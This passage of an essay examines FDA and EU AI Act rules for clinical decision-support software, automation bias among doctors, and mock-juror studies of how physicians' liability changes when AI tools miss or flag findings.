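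The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Newer experiments with mammograms and heart sounds are better evidence that doctors follow wrong advice, though they didn't test whether haste makes this more likely. The FDA's conclusion still seems sensible, because failing the criterion only lets the FDA demand evidence about a tool whose output the doctor has no time to review, and doesn't ban the tool.

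### What changed from 2022

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for non-device software. Several of the guidance's examples of such software produce risk scores.

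Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compared the first January version with the 2022 text. They point out that the FDA still doesn't say single-answer software meets the criteria; it has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that decision. They also note that the agency now expects less detail about how an algorithm works, which they welcome for companies with complex or secret methods. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

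The change on single answers matters most for diagnosis. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. It may name just one diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". But deciding which alternatives are improbable is a large part of making a diagnosis, and here the software does it. In the earlier case of the breathless man with the new knee, a language model proposed pneumonia without mentioning a blood clot. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia" might assume that the software had ruled out a clot.

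### The rule applied to the cases

| Tool | What it analyses | Likely status in the US | Checking one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the left ventricle | Ultrasound images | Device | Seconds for gross errors |
| Weak heart predicted from an ECG | Heart signal | Device | Needs an ultrasound |
| Report drafted from an X-ray | Image | Device | Full search of the image |
| Urgent sepsis warning | Patient record | Device | No direct check |
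| Summary of a radiologist's written findings | Text | May avoid device rules | Compare with the findings |
| Diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory results | Text and single values | May avoid device rules | Close to a full diagnosis |

The criterion about images and signals does not depend on how easily a doctor can check the output. Software that draws an outline on the ventricle is a device that the FDA regulates, even though the outline is among the easiest outputs to check. Software that produces a written diagnosis, which is among the hardest to check, may need no FDA review.

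The distinction has some merit, because many doctors can't read a brain scan but all of them can read a paragraph about a patient. Being able to read the paragraph doesn't make it easy to judge whether it is right, though. In the trials with planted errors, physicians did worse when the written recommendations were wrong, even though they could consult their usual resources.

The exception for urgent decisions is also hard to apply to diagnosis, because a doctor may not know a case is urgent until they diagnose it correctly. For example, the man with the new knee seems to have an ordinary chest infection until someone thinks of a clot.

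The device rules may not cover a general chatbot. Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and a company can sell a chatbot without offering it for diagnosis, even though doctors use it that way. Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA doesn't oversee all the AI in health care.

### Can disclosure help with one patient?

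A doctor can check software's output if the software follows a rule that the doctor could follow too. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure according to practice guidelines. The doctor can open the guideline, see which of its conditions the software matched to the patient, and compare them with the patient's record.

A neural network has no such rule for the doctor to follow. Even if its maker disclosed the method, the patients in the training data and the validation results, the doctor couldn't retrace how it reached an answer. Suppose the validation found that half of the software's flags are correct. The doctor would then know not to start treatment on a flag alone, but the same 50% applies to every flagged patient, so the disclosure doesn't help the doctor tell the correct flags from the wrong ones.

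The facts about the individual patient are more useful. If the screen shows that the software had no surgical history, the doctor can add the knee operation and reconsider. But this only helps with gaps in the data. If the software had the operation on record and gave it too little weight, the screen would show no missing value. As with the heat maps in the Michigan experiment, knowing something about how a model works isn't enough to check its answer.

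For the same reason, doctors judging a single result probably lose little from the FDA's looser disclosure standard. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software may lose more, since it needs details about the data and the validation to judge whether the tool suits its patients.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law doesn't exempt software because someone can review it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

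- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Some of these abilities are much easier to provide than others. A maker can add a stop button or let a radiologist delete a mark. The maker can also warn about automation bias, but the physicians in Pakistan who received wrong advice did worse despite their training. Correct interpretation of an output is harder to guarantee. A doctor can know what a 30% risk of sepsis means but have no way of telling that the figure should be 10%.

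Article 14 also doesn't require a maker to show that overseers catch any particular share of the tool's errors. Technical standards could fill in some of the detail, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it deals with quality management.

Article 26 gives hospitals a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time to do the checking, which matters if a hospital has already cut shifts because it expected faster reports. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

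### Which tools, and from when

Europe's high-risk rules cover AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs a diagnosis needs such an assessment, whether it analyses images or text. So a program that proposes diagnoses from written symptoms could fall outside device regulation in the United States and still be high-risk in Europe. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use could fall outside both sets of rules.

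The medical technology industry tried to get its products exempted from the AI Act's high-risk rules. It wanted a single route to compliance through existing device law, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The political agreement of 7 May 2026 exempted industrial AI but not medical devices.

The same negotiations postponed the rules. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the start date of Article 14 for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For a separate list of uses, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older advice may give hospitals outdated deadlines. In June, Dennstädt and colleagues still gave August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems.

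The new law also keeps and clarifies a grace period for tools already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, a system on the market before the rules start to apply has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using exempt software well after 2028.

The 2028 date may not hold either. The EU is also revising its medical-device law, and TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. TÜV companies earn money by assessing products, so they have an interest in keeping the rules. The European Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

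### What mock jurors decided

Courts have decided few cases about doctors and AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a lung cancer, then decided whether each was liable.

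The researchers varied what the participants learned about AI. For the brain bleed, Bettelheim and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) give these results:

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
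| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. Information about the AI's error rate helped radiologists who disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that many people assume AI is always right until they see its error rate.

These results give radiologists a selfish reason to follow the software's flags. If they wrongly dismiss a flag, it becomes evidence against them. If they order another scan to be safe, the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists recalled 416 of the 2,875 women to whom the software gave its top score. Radiologists afraid to contradict the software would have recalled the other 2,459, nearly all of whom were probably healthy.

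Participants were slightly more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too, though the difference from the version without AI was small. Radiologists therefore have a legal incentive to agree with the tool whether or not it flags something, which defeats the purpose of having a second reader.

A short written case has no lawyers or expert witnesses, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. The participants also judged only cases in which the radiologist had failed the patient. They saw none in which a radiologist had spared a healthy person a needless scan by overruling the software, but a real jury wouldn't see those cases either, because those people have no reason to sue.

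### Does a second reading protect the doctor?

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in Nature Health in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still saw no bleed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other they read it both before and after.

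Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist read the scan twice (74 of 140, or 52.9%) than when the radiologist read it once (106 of 142, or 74.7%). The lower figure was close to that for the version without AI in the earlier study. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, notes that the benefit could come from reading the scan twice or simply from reading it before seeing the AI's answer.

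The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so participants were rewarding visible care. But reading first is a form of cognitive forcing, which produced no overall gain in the heart-sound experiment. Hospitals might adopt two readings mainly as a legal defence, taking more of radiologists' time without making patients safer. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist if the AI had missed the bleed too.

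### Following advice that departs from normal practice

Legal scholars had feared that the law would discourage doctors from using AI. Nicholson Price and colleagues suggested that a doctor who follows unusual advice from AI takes a legal risk, because malpractice law favours standard care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this with a case about chemotherapy. An AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient comes to harm. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

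| | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Tacconelli and colleagues included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries weigh testimony from experts each side hires. All three groups gave their lowest ratings to doctors who rejected standard advice. Accepting unusual advice did not clearly lower a doctor's ratings, contrary to what Price and colleagues had feared.

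The paper calls the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equivalent, but its limit for equivalence was generous. Among Americans, a difference of up to about 0.8 points would have counted as equivalent, which is more than the 0.7-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice. The American results still rule out a large difference. The German sample included only 248 physicians, so a moderate difference remains possible there.

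Choosing a dose also differs from reading a scan in that a doctor can check the AI's advice against the standard dose. A radiologist who dismisses a flag on a scan can't know in advance whether a jury will later regard the flag as correct.

A doctor may eventually face liability for not using AI. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when a validated tool is established and accessible enough that courts can reasonably expect doctors to consider it.

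### Proposals to relieve doctors of the duty

Many critics think a duty to review makes doctors responsible for errors they can't catch. Price and the law professors Rebecca Crootof and Margot Kaminski made a broader version of this argument in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without working out what that person can achieve, and that the person may end up mainly taking the blame. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. For a sepsis score, this would mean testing both whether the score is accurate and whether doctors who use it treat patients better. Toro-Tobon and colleagues raised the same objection to doctors' review duties in the BMJ in 2026.

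The public also tends to blame the doctor. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it still harms a patient. It wants claims to go instead to the manufacturer or vendor, and to hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The association's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to verify.

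"Used as intended" could be a large loophole. If the instructions tell the doctor to review every output, a vendor can argue that a doctor who missed an error didn't follow them. A liability shield would protect doctors reliably only if the law also specified how much review doctors must do.

The association, which represents doctors, would like someone else to carry the burden, and so would the other parties. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools' performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

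### The case for keeping the duty

The doctor often has information that the software lacks. A clinical history improved radiologists' readings but an algorithm's probabilities did not, and a physical examination may reveal a swollen calf that nobody has recorded. Tambone and colleagues say that a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do for a particular patient, who may have reasons to refuse treatment. This is a good argument for keeping doctors involved, but a weaker one for holding them responsible for every error in the output, because knowing the patient well doesn't help a doctor see that an ejection fraction is five points too low.

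Accountability is a stronger reason. A doctor who may have to answer for a decision has a reason to look at the outline before accepting it, and the patient has someone to ask for an explanation. A broad liability shield would protect a doctor who accepts everything without looking as well as one who checks carefully.

Removing the duty could also leave an injured patient with nobody to hold responsible. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death after heart screening, the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law had shielded the doctors too, the family might have had no claim against either. Lawmakers would need to make vendors or hospitals liable before relieving doctors of the duty. Hospitals would also need to audit the tools regularly, which few are yet equipped to do.

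In principle, malpractice law doesn't require clinicians to do the impossible. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the standard in both the United States and Germany as what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. A cardiologist falls short of this standard by accepting an outline that runs through the middle of a valve, but not by accepting one that is a millimetre too wide. Responsibility for the smaller error would fit better with the maker, or with the hospital that failed to audit the tool. But a jury hears about the error after the patient has been harmed, when it is easy to believe that any careful doctor would have seen it.
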